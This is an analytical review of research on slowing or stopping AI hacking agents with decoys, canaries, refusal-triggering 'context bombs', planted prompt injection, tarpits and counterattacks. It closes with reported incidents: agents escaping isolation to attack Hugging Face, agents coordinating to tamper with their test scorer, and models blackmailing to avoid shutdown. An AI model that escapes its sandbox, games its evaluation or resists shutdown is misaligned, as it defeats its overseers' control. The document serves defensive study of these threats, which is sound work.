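In its October study, Tracebit measured how wasted work affected live attacks in its AWS test environment. An agent succeeded if it reached at least one of nine objectives within two hours. The objectives involved reading protected data, running code or gaining more privileges.

The baseline environment already contained ordinary canaries. Tracebit then added nine techniques, first one at a time and then all together, for 11 conditions including the baseline. It tested seven models and completed 773 runs, about ten for each of the 77 combinations of model and condition.

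Tracebit calls all nine techniques "context bombs", a name it first used for planted text that triggers a model's refusals. Some waste the agent's effort, such as staged encryption, which gives it real code-breaking to do, and a slow recovery service, which makes it wait and retry. Others, such as a fake security report that labels real targets as canaries, influence what the agent attacks.

| Model | Runs reaching an objective, canaries only | Runs reaching an objective, all nine techniques added |
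|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | All | 8 of 10 |
| Claude Opus | All | 3 of 10 |
| GLM 5.3 | All | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| All seven models | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |

The average number of objectives reached per run fell from 2.48 to 0.23. The traps also slowed the agents that eventually succeeded. No run with all nine techniques reached an objective in the first five minutes, compared with 41 of the 71 baseline runs.

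Model spending per objective reached rose 23-fold, from $1.33 to $31.10. These figures cover six models and exclude GPT-5.6 Cyber, because Tracebit's cost records for it were incomplete. They include spending on runs that reached no objective. Spending per run rose by a factor of only 1.6 to 3.9, depending on the model, so most of the increase came from agents reaching fewer objectives.

An attacker could choose the best of the six models, so they would not pay the average price. Astra's average cost per run rose from $5.55 to $21.77, while the objectives it achieved fell from 2.4 to 1.1 per run, so its cost per objective rose from about $2.30 to about $20.

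A determined spy could easily pay many times $20 for a company's protected data. The increase in cost matters more to criminals who attack many victims for a small return from each. At Tracebit's six-model average, 1,000 objectives would cost $1,330 with only canaries and $31,100 with all nine techniques.

### Which traps delayed agents, and which stopped them?

Staged encryption delayed GLM 5.3 without stopping it. The model took an average of 4.0 minutes to reach its first objective in the baseline and 31.2 minutes with staged encryption, 7.8 times as long. It succeeded in all ten runs under both conditions. Tracebit's timing figures exclude runs that reach no objective, which could distort other comparisons but does not affect this one.

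The extra 27 minutes could give a person enough time to read an alert and act on it. If the first canary alert came two minutes into the attack, the defender would have about two minutes to cut off a typical baseline run, and about 29 minutes with staged encryption. If nobody responded, GLM would still reach its objective.

The fake security report had almost the opposite effect. Some agents accepted its warnings and stopped before they ran out of time or money, leaving targets that they could have exploited. Used alone, the fake report reduced successful runs by GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40.

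For these four models, the report alone worked nearly as well as the nine techniques together. The fall from 70 of 71 to 13 of 70 therefore suggests that false information can make some models give up on a real target, at least when nobody has warned them about it. The fall is poor evidence that exhaustion works.

Astra's results with all nine techniques look more like a delay. Its average run lengthened from 9 minutes to 81, but it still reached an objective in eight of ten runs, and chance could easily explain the two failures. The drop in objectives per run suggests that the traps limited what it achieved in two hours. But a run could continue after its first objective, so the defender may have gained less than 72 minutes.

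Other fixed traps have occupied agents for much less time. Before building AgentSnare, Wang, Zhao and colleagues tried six types of planted trick on six models. On average, the tricks affected fewer than four of the 20 steps the researchers examined. The difference may be how much work an agent must do to check a trap, as with the RedHerring decoys. An agent may have to break a file's encryption to find out whether the file is worth opening.

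Tracebit acknowledges that parallel attacks would weaken these results. It notes that some attackers have plenty of time and money, and concludes that keeping agents from their objectives matters more than wasting their resources. If each GLM run had a 20% chance of success against all nine techniques, and the runs were independent, at least one of ten parallel runs would succeed within the same two hours about 89% of the time. The true figure could be lower, because copies of the same model may well fall for the same trap.

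### How far Tracebit's results can be trusted

As in June, Tracebit ran the tests in its own environment and had a commercial stake in the results. It is already adding the techniques to its software and describes itself as "naturally biased". The open-ended task may also have favoured the traps, as it may have favoured the canaries in June.

Ten runs per combination are enough to reveal large effects but not to measure them precisely. A model that never succeeds in ten runs could still have a true success rate of up to 31%. Pooling the four models that failed every run, 40 runs in total, lowers that limit to about 9%, but only if all four have the same true success rate.

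Tracebit also excluded refusals, blocks by the model's provider and technical failures, which avoids crediting the traps with failures that had other causes. But if a trap led a model to refuse, the exclusion would hide a benefit of the trap. Longer runs may also have been more likely to fail for technical reasons, in which case the remaining runs would not be typical.

The two-hour limit could make the traps look more effective than they are. A run still following a false lead when time runs out counts as a failed attack, although a real attacker could let it continue. Tracebit says more capable models have already proved harder to deceive, and it expects its research to end up in the training data for new ones.

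### Rate limits and lockouts remain largely untested

No published experiment appears to have run the same attack agent against the same target with and without a rate limit, or with and without account lockout. Tracebit's results cannot substitute for such a test, because a false lead gives an agent very different information from a refused request.

AIRTBench comes closest to testing rate limits, because the platform that hosted its challenges capped requests in every run. Gemini 2.5 Pro hit the limit in 38.1% of its runs and solved the challenge in 34.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hit the limit in 16.4% and solved the challenge in 46.9%. Llama 3.3 70B hit it in 2.1% and solved none.

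AIRTBench suggests that the more advanced models adapted well to the rate limits. But an agent that tries more things sends more requests, so it will hit the limit more often whether or not it copes well. Without comparison runs that had no limit, we can't tell how many more challenges Gemini would have solved.

One task in *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) tested whether agents slow down when a server responds that they are sending too many requests. Eight models attempted each of the benchmark's 14 tasks five times, and a panel of three language models judged whether the agents had worked discreetly. Across all the tasks, no model both succeeded and stayed discreet in more than 54% of its runs. The rate-limit task can show whether an agent is careful, but it can't show whether a rate limit would stop an attack, because Dawson and Wood designed every task so that a reckless agent could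 also solve it.

Researchers have mostly avoided account lockouts in their tests. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), the instructions steered the agent away from password guessing that would lock accounts. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, dos Santos (2026) used a harness that blocked such guessing automatically. The harness, running on Claude Opus 4.8, took over all three parts of a Windows test network in 134 minutes. These precautions make sense for professional testers, who don't want to lock a client's staff out of their accounts. A criminal's agent might not take them, and could lock accounts before it guessed a password.

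Software applies rate limits and lockouts automatically, so researchers can test them without active defenders. RAND notes that tests with active defenders are complex and expensive, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill, but this doesn't explain the lack of tests here. Researchers could add rate limits and lockouts to an existing benchmark and repeat the attacks with several copies of the agent and several network addresses. They would also need to simulate ordinary users, since a limit strict enough to stop an agent might also lock out many of them.

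## Can planted text make an agent stop itself?

A defender can plant text that leads an attack agent's model to follow an instruction or refuse to continue. In July 2026, Tracebit reported that text designed to trigger refusals had cut the share of attack runs that gained administrator access from 57% to 5%. The result depends on safeguards in the model or at the company that runs it, and not every attacker's model has them. Some researchers have also used decoys to run their own code on the attacker's side, which may be illegal outside a laboratory.

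### Why a model may obey or refuse

A model receives its operator's instructions and the target's responses in the same prompt. Developers train models to give the operator priority, but the model still has to work out which text is an instruction and which is data. If it gets this wrong, it may follow an instruction from the target. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) calls the deliberate use of this weakness against attackers "defensive prompt injection".

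Refusals come instead from safeguards. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and some companies that run models also block certain text before the model responds. Text in the target can set off either safeguard, even if the operator asked for nothing it forbids. Tracebit's original context bombs were texts of this kind.

Developers want models to ignore instructions in untrusted text, so defences that rely on obedience should get weaker as models improve. Context bombs, which rely on refusals, may work for longer because developers want to keep refusals. But developers also want to avoid mistaken refusals, and stopping work because of text in a file is arguably one.

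### The first experiments

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduced Mantis, a system that sends planted instructions to a client once it has attacked a decoy. In Mantis's tarpit mode, the instructions lead the agent into an endless, useless task. In its counterattack mode, they lead the agent to give the defender control of the machine it runs on.

The researchers tested three agents, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three capture-the-flag machines rated "very easy". Each agent had up to 30 rounds per attack. Without a defence, the agents captured the flag in 134 of 150 runs. With Mantis, they captured it in 5 of 150 runs in tarpit mode and 6 of 300 in counterattack mode.

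The counterattack figure doesn't show that the agent would have failed if its attack had continued, because a run seems to have ended as soon as the defender gained control. The tarpit figure is better evidence of an interruption, since the agent had to stay in the trap until its rounds ran out.

Pasquini and colleagues deliberately chose easy machines, which they considered the hardest test because an agent that can quickly find the real flaw leaves the defence little time to work. They also tried two harder machines, but the agent never broke into those even without a defence, so those tests couldn't show whether Mantis worked.

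In the same year, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2024) proposed 11 strategies against attack agents in *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*. One was to persuade the model to stop, and another was to trigger its safeguards, which is the idea behind context bombs. They tested planted text on four models, using the instructions from four penetration-testing tools, and had GPT-4o judge whether each response changed as intended.

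The best combination of technique and surrounding material worked at least 90% of the time on every model. The average across all combinations ranged from 55% to 77%, depending on the model. Picking the best of many combinations after seeing the results tends to overstate how well it works, so the averages may be a better guide to what a defender could expect from an untested text.

These tests also covered only a single response, whereas an agent in a real attack has usually built up a long record before it reaches any planted text. Cox later found that text that triggers a refusal in a single short prompt mostly fails mid-attack, when it is a small part of the model's input. The 2024 results therefore probably overstate how well the same text would work in practice.

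Planted text can also help detect agents without stopping them. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a public honeypot that used planted text and measured how quickly each visitor responded. In about three months, it recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and identified only eight potential AI agents. At the time, a defence that worked only on language models would have affected almost none of the attacks reaching that honeypot.

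### Newer models are harder to command

Fixed instructions have become less effective since then, although *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) shows that a capable AI system can still reliably get models to follow planted text. In a laboratory test by the security company NebuSec, ARTEX resisted direct commands, downloading seven of eight planted prompts but carrying out none of them, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026). With only eight prompts, the true success rate could be as high as about 37%.

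*INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models on long tasks, with 41,824 attempts to mislead them through planted text. A substantial share of the attempts succeeded, and more capable models were not automatically safer. The most effective single defence was adding protective instructions to the agent's own prompt, which any harness can do. A defender therefore cannot predict from the model alone how an attack agent will respond.

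Mantis's results against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are thus weak evidence of how well it would work now. Repeating the tests with current models and harnesses, on targets they can reliably break into, would show how much of the effect remains.

### Tracebit's July test of refusals

Tracebit tested context bombs in the same kind of AWS account it used for its canary studies. Five models carried out 152 attack runs, some in an account without decoys and others in an account that was identical except for one decoy containing a context bomb. Tracebit did not tell the agents to expect deception.

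To choose the text, Tracebit first ran agents on routine tasks in a small simulated account. It discarded most of the candidates and used the best ones in the full test. Cox reported the following results:

| Models and outcome | No decoy | Context bomb |
|---|---|---|
| All five: administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| All five: administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| All five: at least one attack route completed | 91% | 15% |
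| Claude Opus 4.8: administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2: administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro: at least one attack route completed | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro: at least one attack route completed | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6: at least one attack route completed | 80% | 22% |

The average number of attack routes completed per run also fell, from 1.53 to 0.16. These differences are too large for chance to explain, but the results for individual models are less certain. If Tracebit divided the runs evenly, each model had about 15 runs under each condition. An agent that failed in all 15 could still have a true success rate of up to about 22%.

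The context bomb did not prevent every theft. Agents sometimes completed a less serious attack, such as reading particular protected data, before they reached the planted text. An attacker who wanted only that data would have succeeded. However, every run that completed an attack route set off a canary alert.

Tracebit did not test the same decoy with harmless contents, so the comparison does not separate the text's effect from the decoy's. The decoy alone probably explains little of the result, since ordinary canaries stopped almost no runs in Tracebit's October baseline. But the baseline used a different mix of models and counted different objectives, so it is an imperfect substitute for that test.

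As in its other studies, Tracebit was testing technology that it sells, and its open-ended task favoured the defence.

The study also treated the end of a run as the end of the attack. A real operator could notice that the agent had stopped and continue by hand, and Tracebit acknowledges that a context bomb won't stop a human. The defender would still have the alert and some extra time, which is why Cox advises customers to investigate and contain the attacker even if the agent stops.

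### What if the attacker's model has no safeguards?

Anyone who can download a model's weights can retrain it not to refuse. Context bombs work by triggering refusals, so they could lose most of their effect against such "uncensored" models. Tracebit has not tested them on these models. Planted instructions might still work, because removing refusals doesn't teach a model to distinguish its operator's orders from text it reads in the target.

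Some of the July results may depend as much on the company running the model as on the model itself. Cox says the Chinese models were affected when agents reached them through Chinese providers. In one example, DeepSeek's service returned an error and the run halted, which is different from the model refusing. The published results do not separate service errors from refusals. A copy running on an attacker's own computer would not pass through the provider's filter, and nobody has shown how often the same text would stop it.

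Anthropic had given Tracebit an exemption that let Claude Opus 4.8 carry out cyberattacks, but the context bomb still stopped it. A model that will carry out cyberattacks can therefore still have other safeguards. Tracebit could not test Claude Fable 5 because the model's safeguards blocked the whole exercise. It also had no results for OpenAI's models, so the study covers only some of the models a capable attacker might use.

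### Filters and retraining

A harness can also check text before the main model reads it. *PromptArmor* (2025) describes a defense for legitimate agents in which a separate model finds and removes planted instructions. The defense worked even when the separate model was itself vulnerable to prompt injection, and it also worked against attacks designed to evade it. An attack agent with a similar filter would probably be harder to control with planted text.

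*PromptArmor*'s effect on context bombs is less clear, because it looks for instructions, and text can trigger a refusal without giving any. Tracebit found that adding prompt injection made its context bombs more effective in many cases, so a filter might weaken them without making them useless, but nobody has published a test of this.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues argue that filters also harm the attacker. If a filter removes a genuine response from the target, the agent may lose information it needs or stop altogether. But the evidence they cite for high false-alarm rates dates from 2024 or earlier, and filters may have improved since.

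*INFUSE* found that safety filters built for conversations often fail to recognise harmful text planted in an agent's surroundings. This could help a defender get a planted instruction past an attacker's filter, but it could also cause a provider's filter to miss a context bomb that the defender was relying on.

Retraining could remove the effect even if the attacker does nothing. Suppose a company asks its coding agent to tidy a folder, and one file contains a passage on a forbidden subject. The developer would want the agent to ignore the passage and finish the job. Training a model to do this would also make context bombs less effective, even though the model would still refuse requests for help with the forbidden subject.

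Tracebit says safeguards vary between models and versions, so it tests and updates a set of texts. It has published these texts, which lets other defenders use them but makes them easier for developers and attackers to study. Its October study excluded refusals, so it does not show whether the texts still work.

### The risk to defenders' own AI tools

Organisations increasingly use AI agents inside the systems they want to protect, and planted text might stop those agents too. A coding agent could read it and stop in the middle of a repair. An AI tool investigating a canary alert might open the decoy to see what the attacker had read, and then stop.

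Attackers already exploit this weakness in defensive tools. Cox cites a 2025 report by the security company Check Point on malware with embedded instructions telling AI analysis tools to call it harmless. Another company, Socket, found text in malicious software packages that was meant to make such tools refuse. Defenders therefore have good reason to make their own tools resistant to planted text, but if attackers use the same models, this could also make context bombs less useful.

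Different texts stop different models, so Cox suggests planting one that affects models the organisation doesn't use. This protects its own agents but leaves the organisation exposed to attackers who use the same model as its staff. Many organisations use several models, sometimes without the security team's knowledge, which makes it harder to choose a safe text.

Cox also argues that legitimate agents are less likely to find the text because they usually look for something specific, whereas attackers search everything. This won't always hold, since coding agents at Tracebit's own customers do read canaries.

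If planted text stops a legitimate agent by mistake, the harm is limited and easy to see. The user is inconvenienced but can restart the agent, whereas a customer wrongly sent to a shadow copy may not notice anything wrong. The danger is greater for automated systems that nobody is watching, where a stopped agent could leave an important job unfinished.

Tracebit measured how well context bombs stopped attackers but did not publish how often they stopped legitimate agents. A useful test would be to run an organisation's usual agents on ordinary work for a month in an account containing context bombs, and count how often the bombs stopped them.

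### Counterattack

Some honeypots go beyond stopping an agent and run the defender's code on the attacker's side. AgentTrap's attempt to capture an agent's API key was a milder version of this. In principle, a defender could use this access to identify the attacker or shut down the agent.

NebuSec built seven honeypots, called ArtexPot, to test this on ARTEX. NebuSec's code ran inside ARTEX's container, the isolated environment that holds the agent's software, in 33 of 36 runs on the first six honeypots and in all eight runs on the seventh, which NebuSec added later. The fastest success took 27 seconds. David (2026) explains in *ARTEX Honeypots* that the container also held the operator's passwords and keys, and that none of the successful honeypots used prompt injection, so an agent that ignores planted instructions can still expose its operator.

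NebuSec did not break out of the container into the host computer. It chose the scenarios, tested only one version of ARTEX, and gave the two models different tasks, so 33 of 36 is not an estimate of how often the method would work on real attackers. The Hacker News reported that the Danish consultancy Baldur Security also got its own code to execute inside ARTEX's container, in a single documented run. Neither test measured whether a counterattack protected a real system while the agent was attacking it.

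The main legal objection is that the attacker's computer still belongs to somebody else. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. The Act exempts authorized work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not a victim who retaliates. Even a honeypot that collects only a little information from the attacker's machine could therefore create a legal risk.

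The computer may not belong to the attacker. Criminals often work through hijacked machines, so a counterattack could expose or damage another victim's data. ARTEX is also a penetration-testing tool, and a legitimate tester who reached a honeypot by mistake could lose control of a customer's passwords. Contact with a decoy is good evidence that a program has done something unexpected, but it does not show who owns the computer running it.

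NebuSec defends ArtexPot as research. According to David, NebuSec designed its public honeypot to collect basic information and then disconnect without keeping access, and it warns that unauthorised hacking back is illegal in many jurisdictions. NebuSec's *ArtexPot* page is less cautious, describing "Honeypots that hack the hacking agent back". NebuSec has published the code, so others can decide how to use it.

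Pasquini and colleagues defend Mantis on the grounds that it responds only after the agent has exploited a decoy, which they take as evidence of malicious intent. They still accept that legal and ethical concerns limit counterattacks, and that the defender could reach little if the agent were well isolated. They propose the tarpit as the more general option because it can occupy the agent without entering anyone else's computer.

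## Do agents recognise traps, and do they then avoid them?

Decoys, canaries and planted text all depend to some extent on the agent not seeing through them. An agent could resist them in four ways:

- noticing that something is a trap
- avoiding the trap
- returning to the real target after falling for the trap
- persisting after the defender has denied it access

An agent can recognise a trap, avoid it, or recover after being delayed or cut off, and it can do any one of these without the others. It might call a file a trap and open it anyway, or waste an hour on a decoy and then break into the real system. Each behaviour matters for different defences. A canary fails if the agent never touches it, whether or not the agent suspects a trap. A decoy meant to keep an agent busy fails if the agent returns to the real target in time, and revoking access fails if the agent keeps trying until it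 finds another way in.

Researchers have mostly used a questionnaire to measure whether agents notice and avoid traps, and live tests to measure whether they return to the target. No published experiment appears to have set out to measure whether agents persist after a refusal. The closest evidence comes incidentally from one of Ghifiardi's team tests, in which agents that had lost their access kept sending requests, including some that reused the canary key.

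### A questionnaire for models

*Honeyquest for LLMs* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026) is the largest study of whether models notice traps and avoid them. The researchers gave the questionnaire by Kahlhofer and colleagues to 21 language models from ten providers. In each of 174 excerpts, the models marked the lines they would attack and those they suspected were traps. The study counts 10,962 decisions, three for each model and excerpt, so the researchers presumably asked every question three times. They work for Horizon3.ai, which sells security testing and summarised the results in a whitepaper, *Hacking the Hackers*.

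The models took the bait about twice as often as the 47 people in the original study:

| Type of excerpt | Models that took the bait | People who took the bait |
|---|---|---|
| File listings | 82% | 42% |
| Web-server configuration files | 87% | 54% |
| Web-server responses | 84% | 36% |
| Requests to a web server | 70% | 30% |
| All excerpts | 78.5% | 37% |

Even the most careful model, Kimi K2 Thinking, fell for the traps 61% of the time. The models also identified real weaknesses 77.6% of the time, compared with 44% for people.

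Both differences could arise because the models simply marked more lines for attack than people did. A participant who marked every line would find all of the weaknesses and fall for all of the traps. If so, the models' higher scores would be weak evidence of how strongly the bait attracted them. The whitepaper doesn't report how often they marked harmless lines, which would help to settle this.

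Prinos and colleagues also tested whether a trap drew attackers away from a real weakness beside it. With human attackers, it had reduced attacks on the real weakness by 22%. For models, their whitepaper reports an effect of "+9.9%" that was not statistically significant, and it is unclear whether this means an increase or a reduction. They conclude that defenders should use decoys to detect AI attackers and stop relying on decoys to misdirect them.

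That conclusion fits the failure of the 13 fixed decoys in the AgentSnare study. But AgentSnare itself kept agents away from the real target, and a questionnaire made of fixed excerpts can't test a decoy that responds to the agent.

The whitepaper's explanation is that "a parallelized agent" can follow the decoy and also attack the real weakness. But the models in the study did not run in parallel. Each read a short excerpt and could mark any number of lines. A live agent has to use part of its budget on every lead it follows, so a decoy can use up some of that budget even if the agent also notices the real weakness.

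### The recognition–action gap

Prinos and colleagues found that when a model named a trap in its written reasoning, it still attacked the trap 73.4% of the time and avoided it only 20% of the time. They call this the recognition–action gap.

Models that noticed traps more often were not clearly better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of its reasoning and took the bait 73% of the time, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned one in only 10% and took the bait 68% of the time. Across the models, the rank correlation between recognition and action was 0.08 (p = 0.73). With only 21 models, that result is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.36 to 0.49, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible.

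The correlation is across models, so it doesn't show whether a given model is more careful with the traps it notices than with those it misses. The other figures suggest recognition may help a little. If the models had named half of the traps, for example, they could have reached the overall attack rate of 78.5% only by attacking unnamed traps about 84% of the time, roughly ten percentage points more often than named ones.

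The study also leaves it unclear how well models recognise traps. A model that called every excerpt suspicious would get a perfect score for noticing traps without distinguishing them from genuine content. Kahlhofer and colleagues measured such false suspicions in people, but the whitepaper gives no figure for models. The questionnaire may also have prompted models to mention traps by asking for them.

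The whitepaper's examples are weaker than its headline claim of a recognition–action gap. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 attacked a planted trap after writing, "Nothing here is shaped like deliberate bait," so it had failed to recognise the trap. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 thought that a line was possibly a honeypot "but worth probing". In the third, Kimi K2.5 correctly identified two lines as decoys, then attacked a different trap that it had not identified. Roh and colleagues saw something similar with ARTEX, which sometimes dismissed one decoy and trusted another in its reports.

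Opus 4.7's choice may even have been sensible. Let q be the probability that a line is a trap, V the value of the line to the attacker if it is real, and C the cost of touching a trap. Attacking the line is worthwhile on average if

(1 − q) × V > q × C

which is the same as q < V / (V + C). The questionnaire had no penalty for touching a trap, so C was zero, and a model had reason to attack any line that it wasn't certain was fake. If being caught cost nine times as much as a real weakness was worth, the model should attack only when the probability of a trap was below 10%. People faced no penalty either, and they took the bait half as often, but they may have brought habits from work in which being caught does matter.

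Newer versions of some models took the bait less often. The rate fell from 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 77% for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Opus 4.8, and from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5. For Moonshot's Kimi models, it rose from 61% for K2 Thinking to 92% for the later K2.5. The whitepaper argues that greater capability does not make models more resistant, whereas Tracebit found more capable models harder to deceive in its live tests. The Claude and GPT results somewhat support Tracebit's finding, though all these models still took the bait most of the time.

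The whitepaper also advises defenders to make bait obvious. It notes that models took obvious bait, such as fake passwords and keys, 83% to 100% of the time, while people recognised the same bait 46% to 66% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures how often models attacked the bait and the second how often people recognised it. The study's main result is that a model can recognise bait and still attack it.

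### What a single answer leaves out

Each model answered in a single turn, with one fixed prompt, no tools and no memory (hrbrmstr, 2026, *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, a blog post about the study). The researchers chose this setup to separate a model's judgement from the harness around it, and they call for further tests with the harness included.

A live agent can investigate a suspicious lead before committing to it, and may give it up after one check, as agents did with several of the fixed decoys in the AgentSnare study. It can also do worse than the questionnaire suggests, because a trap that looks doubtful at first may become more convincing as it responds to the agent. The questionnaire covers only reconnaissance, not what a model would do after breaking in.

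The live canary tests are therefore better evidence that models trip real alarms. A questionnaire also can't show whether an agent would come across a decoy, because it presents the decoy directly to the model.

### Returning to the real target

Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLSD*, tested agents with tools, which could act on what they read. They built 11 web hacking challenges and added one misleading item at a time to the sites' pages, without changing the real flaw or how to exploit it. The 14 items included pointers to a false objective, tempting pages that led nowhere and false signs of success. The agents had 30 minutes per run, and nobody warned them about traps.

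Without traps, six models captured 136 of 330 flags (41%). The researchers then concentrated on the five challenges that the models had solved most often, because a trap can't reduce a success rate that is already near zero. They tested all 14 traps on three models that they ran on their own machines. OpenAI's GPT-5 was more expensive to run, so they tested it with only the five traps that had hindered the other models most.

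Gemma-4 31B captured nearly as many flags with the traps as without them. GPT-OSS 120B typically lost half to two-thirds of its successes to the two most damaging types of trap, which sent agents after a false objective or offered them tempting dead ends. DeepSeek-V4 Flash's losses fell between those of these two models, and GPT-5 also lost some successes.

Agents that still captured the flag typically needed about 20 extra turns. Successful runs without traps had taken only about 10 to 30 turns, so the traps could double the work. Gemma's runs also grew longer, which suggests that it spent time on the traps before returning to the real target. If someone had been actively defending the network, the extra turns could have given them time to cut the agents off.

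Golinelli and colleagues conclude that models that are better at solving the challenges without traps are more robust when traps are added. Their results don't support this well. Without traps, DeepSeek captured 24 of 25 flags on the five challenges and Gemma captured 22, but traps affected Gemma much less. Across all 11 challenges, DeepSeek captured 24 flags and GPT-OSS captured 23, but traps affected GPT-OSS far more. Three models are also too few to establish a pattern.

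The losses may also be slightly overstated. The researchers chose the challenges partly because models had done well on them in five runs each. Some of those results were probably lucky, so success rates would probably have fallen a little in later runs even without traps. Such luck is unlikely to explain why GPT-OSS lost so much or why Gemma kept nearly all of its successes.

### The dispute over warnings

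Whether an agent notices a trap depends partly on what it knows. In *Rouxii* (Cordeiro and colleagues, 2026), giving an agent information about known honeypots raised its rate of correct identification from 19% to 97%. In Tracebit's June study, warning agents about possible deception cut the share of runs ending in full compromise from 20% to 3%, even though the recognition–action gap suggests that such knowledge might make little difference to what an agent does.

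hrbrmstr calls this the most practically interesting conflict in the questionnaire study. Prinos and colleagues point it out themselves and ask for experiments to find the cause, which could be the test environment, the prompt, the type of deception or something else.

The conflict is smaller than it first appears, because the questionnaire had no unwarned group. Every model received instructions to mark traps, which warned it that traps might be present. The 78.5% is therefore closer to a result for warned models, and the study doesn't show what effect a warning has.

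The two studies also agree where they measured similar things. Warned agents in Tracebit's account still set off canaries, as Art reported, and models given the questionnaire still attacked lines they had called traps. The studies differ on damage, which only Tracebit measured. Cox says the warning made agents less likely "to reach the worst outcomes", which could be true even if they touched nearly as many decoys as before.

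The difference in tasks could explain a lot, because an agent needs many successful steps to take over an account and a small change in each decision compounds. If a full compromise took ten steps, and a warning made the agent 17% less likely to complete each one, its overall success rate would fall by about 85%, the same relative fall as from 20% to 3%. On a questionnaire, where each answer stands alone, a 17% change would be much less striking.

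The prompt may also have mattered. Tracebit told agents in its July tests to be stealthy where possible. If the June agents had the same instruction, a warning would have given them a reason to hold back, since touching a decoy would mean failing at part of the task. The questionnaire gave models no similar reason, because nothing happened to a model that chose a trap.

The decoys also differed: the questionnaire's trap was a line in a short excerpt that the model had to read anyway, whereas Tracebit's canaries sat among hundreds of cloud resources, and an agent could choose not to open them. Warned agents might therefore have explored less of the account and missed the parts they needed for a full compromise.

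Alternatively, the warning may have made agents cautious about everything. An agent that expects to be watched may decide not to leave a lasting foothold, which Tracebit required for a full compromise, but it could still steal data. In October, a false report made some of Tracebit's agents so cautious that they left real targets alone.

Warning an attacking agent about decoys can also help it. A warning made the RedHerring decoys less effective in a test where the model was searching source code and could check a suspicious passage without setting off an alarm. Warnings may help agents when false leads are the main obstacle, but hinder them if the agents start to doubt real targets.

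Researchers could separate general caution from better detection of decoys by warning agents in an account that contains no decoys. If the warning reduced damage as much there as in an account full of decoys, caution would be the better explanation. The Tularosa study included a group of people who were warned about decoys when there were none. hrbrmstr describes Tracebit's June study as a replication of Tularosa, and both studies had four conditions, so Tracebit's data may already include this comparison.

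Before reporting its June results, Tracebit had expected models to be harder to catch, because it worried that they could process enough data to spot decoys and avoid them. By October, it was arguing that it would be very difficult to train a model to attack well without falling for deception, because an attacker has to explore unfamiliar systems and follow promising leads. Tracebit sells decoys, so it has an interest in making this argument. But it is a plausible explanation for why agents recognise traps and still trigger them, since trying a lead is often the only way to find out whether it is real. This explanation applies less to an agent that already knows where to go.

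### Do agents try to avoid being stopped?

None of these experiments can show that an agent wants to avoid being stopped, even if it avoids a canary or keeps going after a refusal. The researchers gave every agent an objective, and staying active helped the agent reach it, so an agent that cared only about its task would behave the same way as one that also wanted to keep running.

The retries in Ghifiardi's test look more like persistence. The agent could not regain access by retrying the key that had triggered the revocation, and could only reveal itself again. A small model that had lost track of why its requests were failing could easily do this.

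More capable agents can persist in more elaborate ways. METR (2026) investigated the attack on Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 agents were communicating through an unauthorised message board, although their developer had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents used the board to organise projects for fooling or tampering with the program that scored their test. This seriously breached the limits on them, but the purpose of the projects was still to get a higher score on the test they had been given.

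Stronger evidence that models act to avoid being stopped comes from outside cyberattack experiments. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall earlier test scenarios in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Those models acted against the shutdown itself, whereas an agent that avoids a decoy may only be choosing a better route to its target. However, the scenarios were artificial and don't show how often an attack agent would do anything similar.

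The models usually chose suspected traps on the questionnaire, but this doesn't show that they had no wish to avoid capture. Choosing a trap there could not get a model caught or end its run, so even a model that wanted to avoid capture had no reason to leave suspected traps alone.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by removing the reason to continue. The agent's operator would tell it that the task was finished or cancelled, and the defender would then revoke its access. An agent that had only been pursuing the task should accept this, so persistence at the task could not explain an attempt to regain access. The researchers would have to check that the agent had understood the message, because an agent that had missed it would also try to regain access.

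## What has stopped autonomous attacks in real incidents?

In the incidents that companies have described publicly, people stopped AI agents by cutting off their network access, cancelling credentials, shutting down the model or closing the attacker's account. Some agents were still active at the time, but these measures often came late. In the best-documented case, an intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company cut the agents off more than 20 hours after they had downloaded private data they were looking for.

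### How the Hugging Face intrusion unfolded

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was measuring how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model trained to be highly persistent was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents were supposed to solve hacking exercises in an environment cut off from the internet, but on 8 July they got online. They later guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and attacked it, though nobody had told them to.

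Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's summary of what happened next. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dating from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. For the first two days, the agents were mostly preparing the attack from other companies' systems. OpenAI dates the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's own servers to 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and the first command the agents ran there to 16:07 UTC that day. Hugging Face's defenders therefore had much less than four and a half days to respond. The last recorded action came about 58 hours after the first leak and about 46 hours after the first command.

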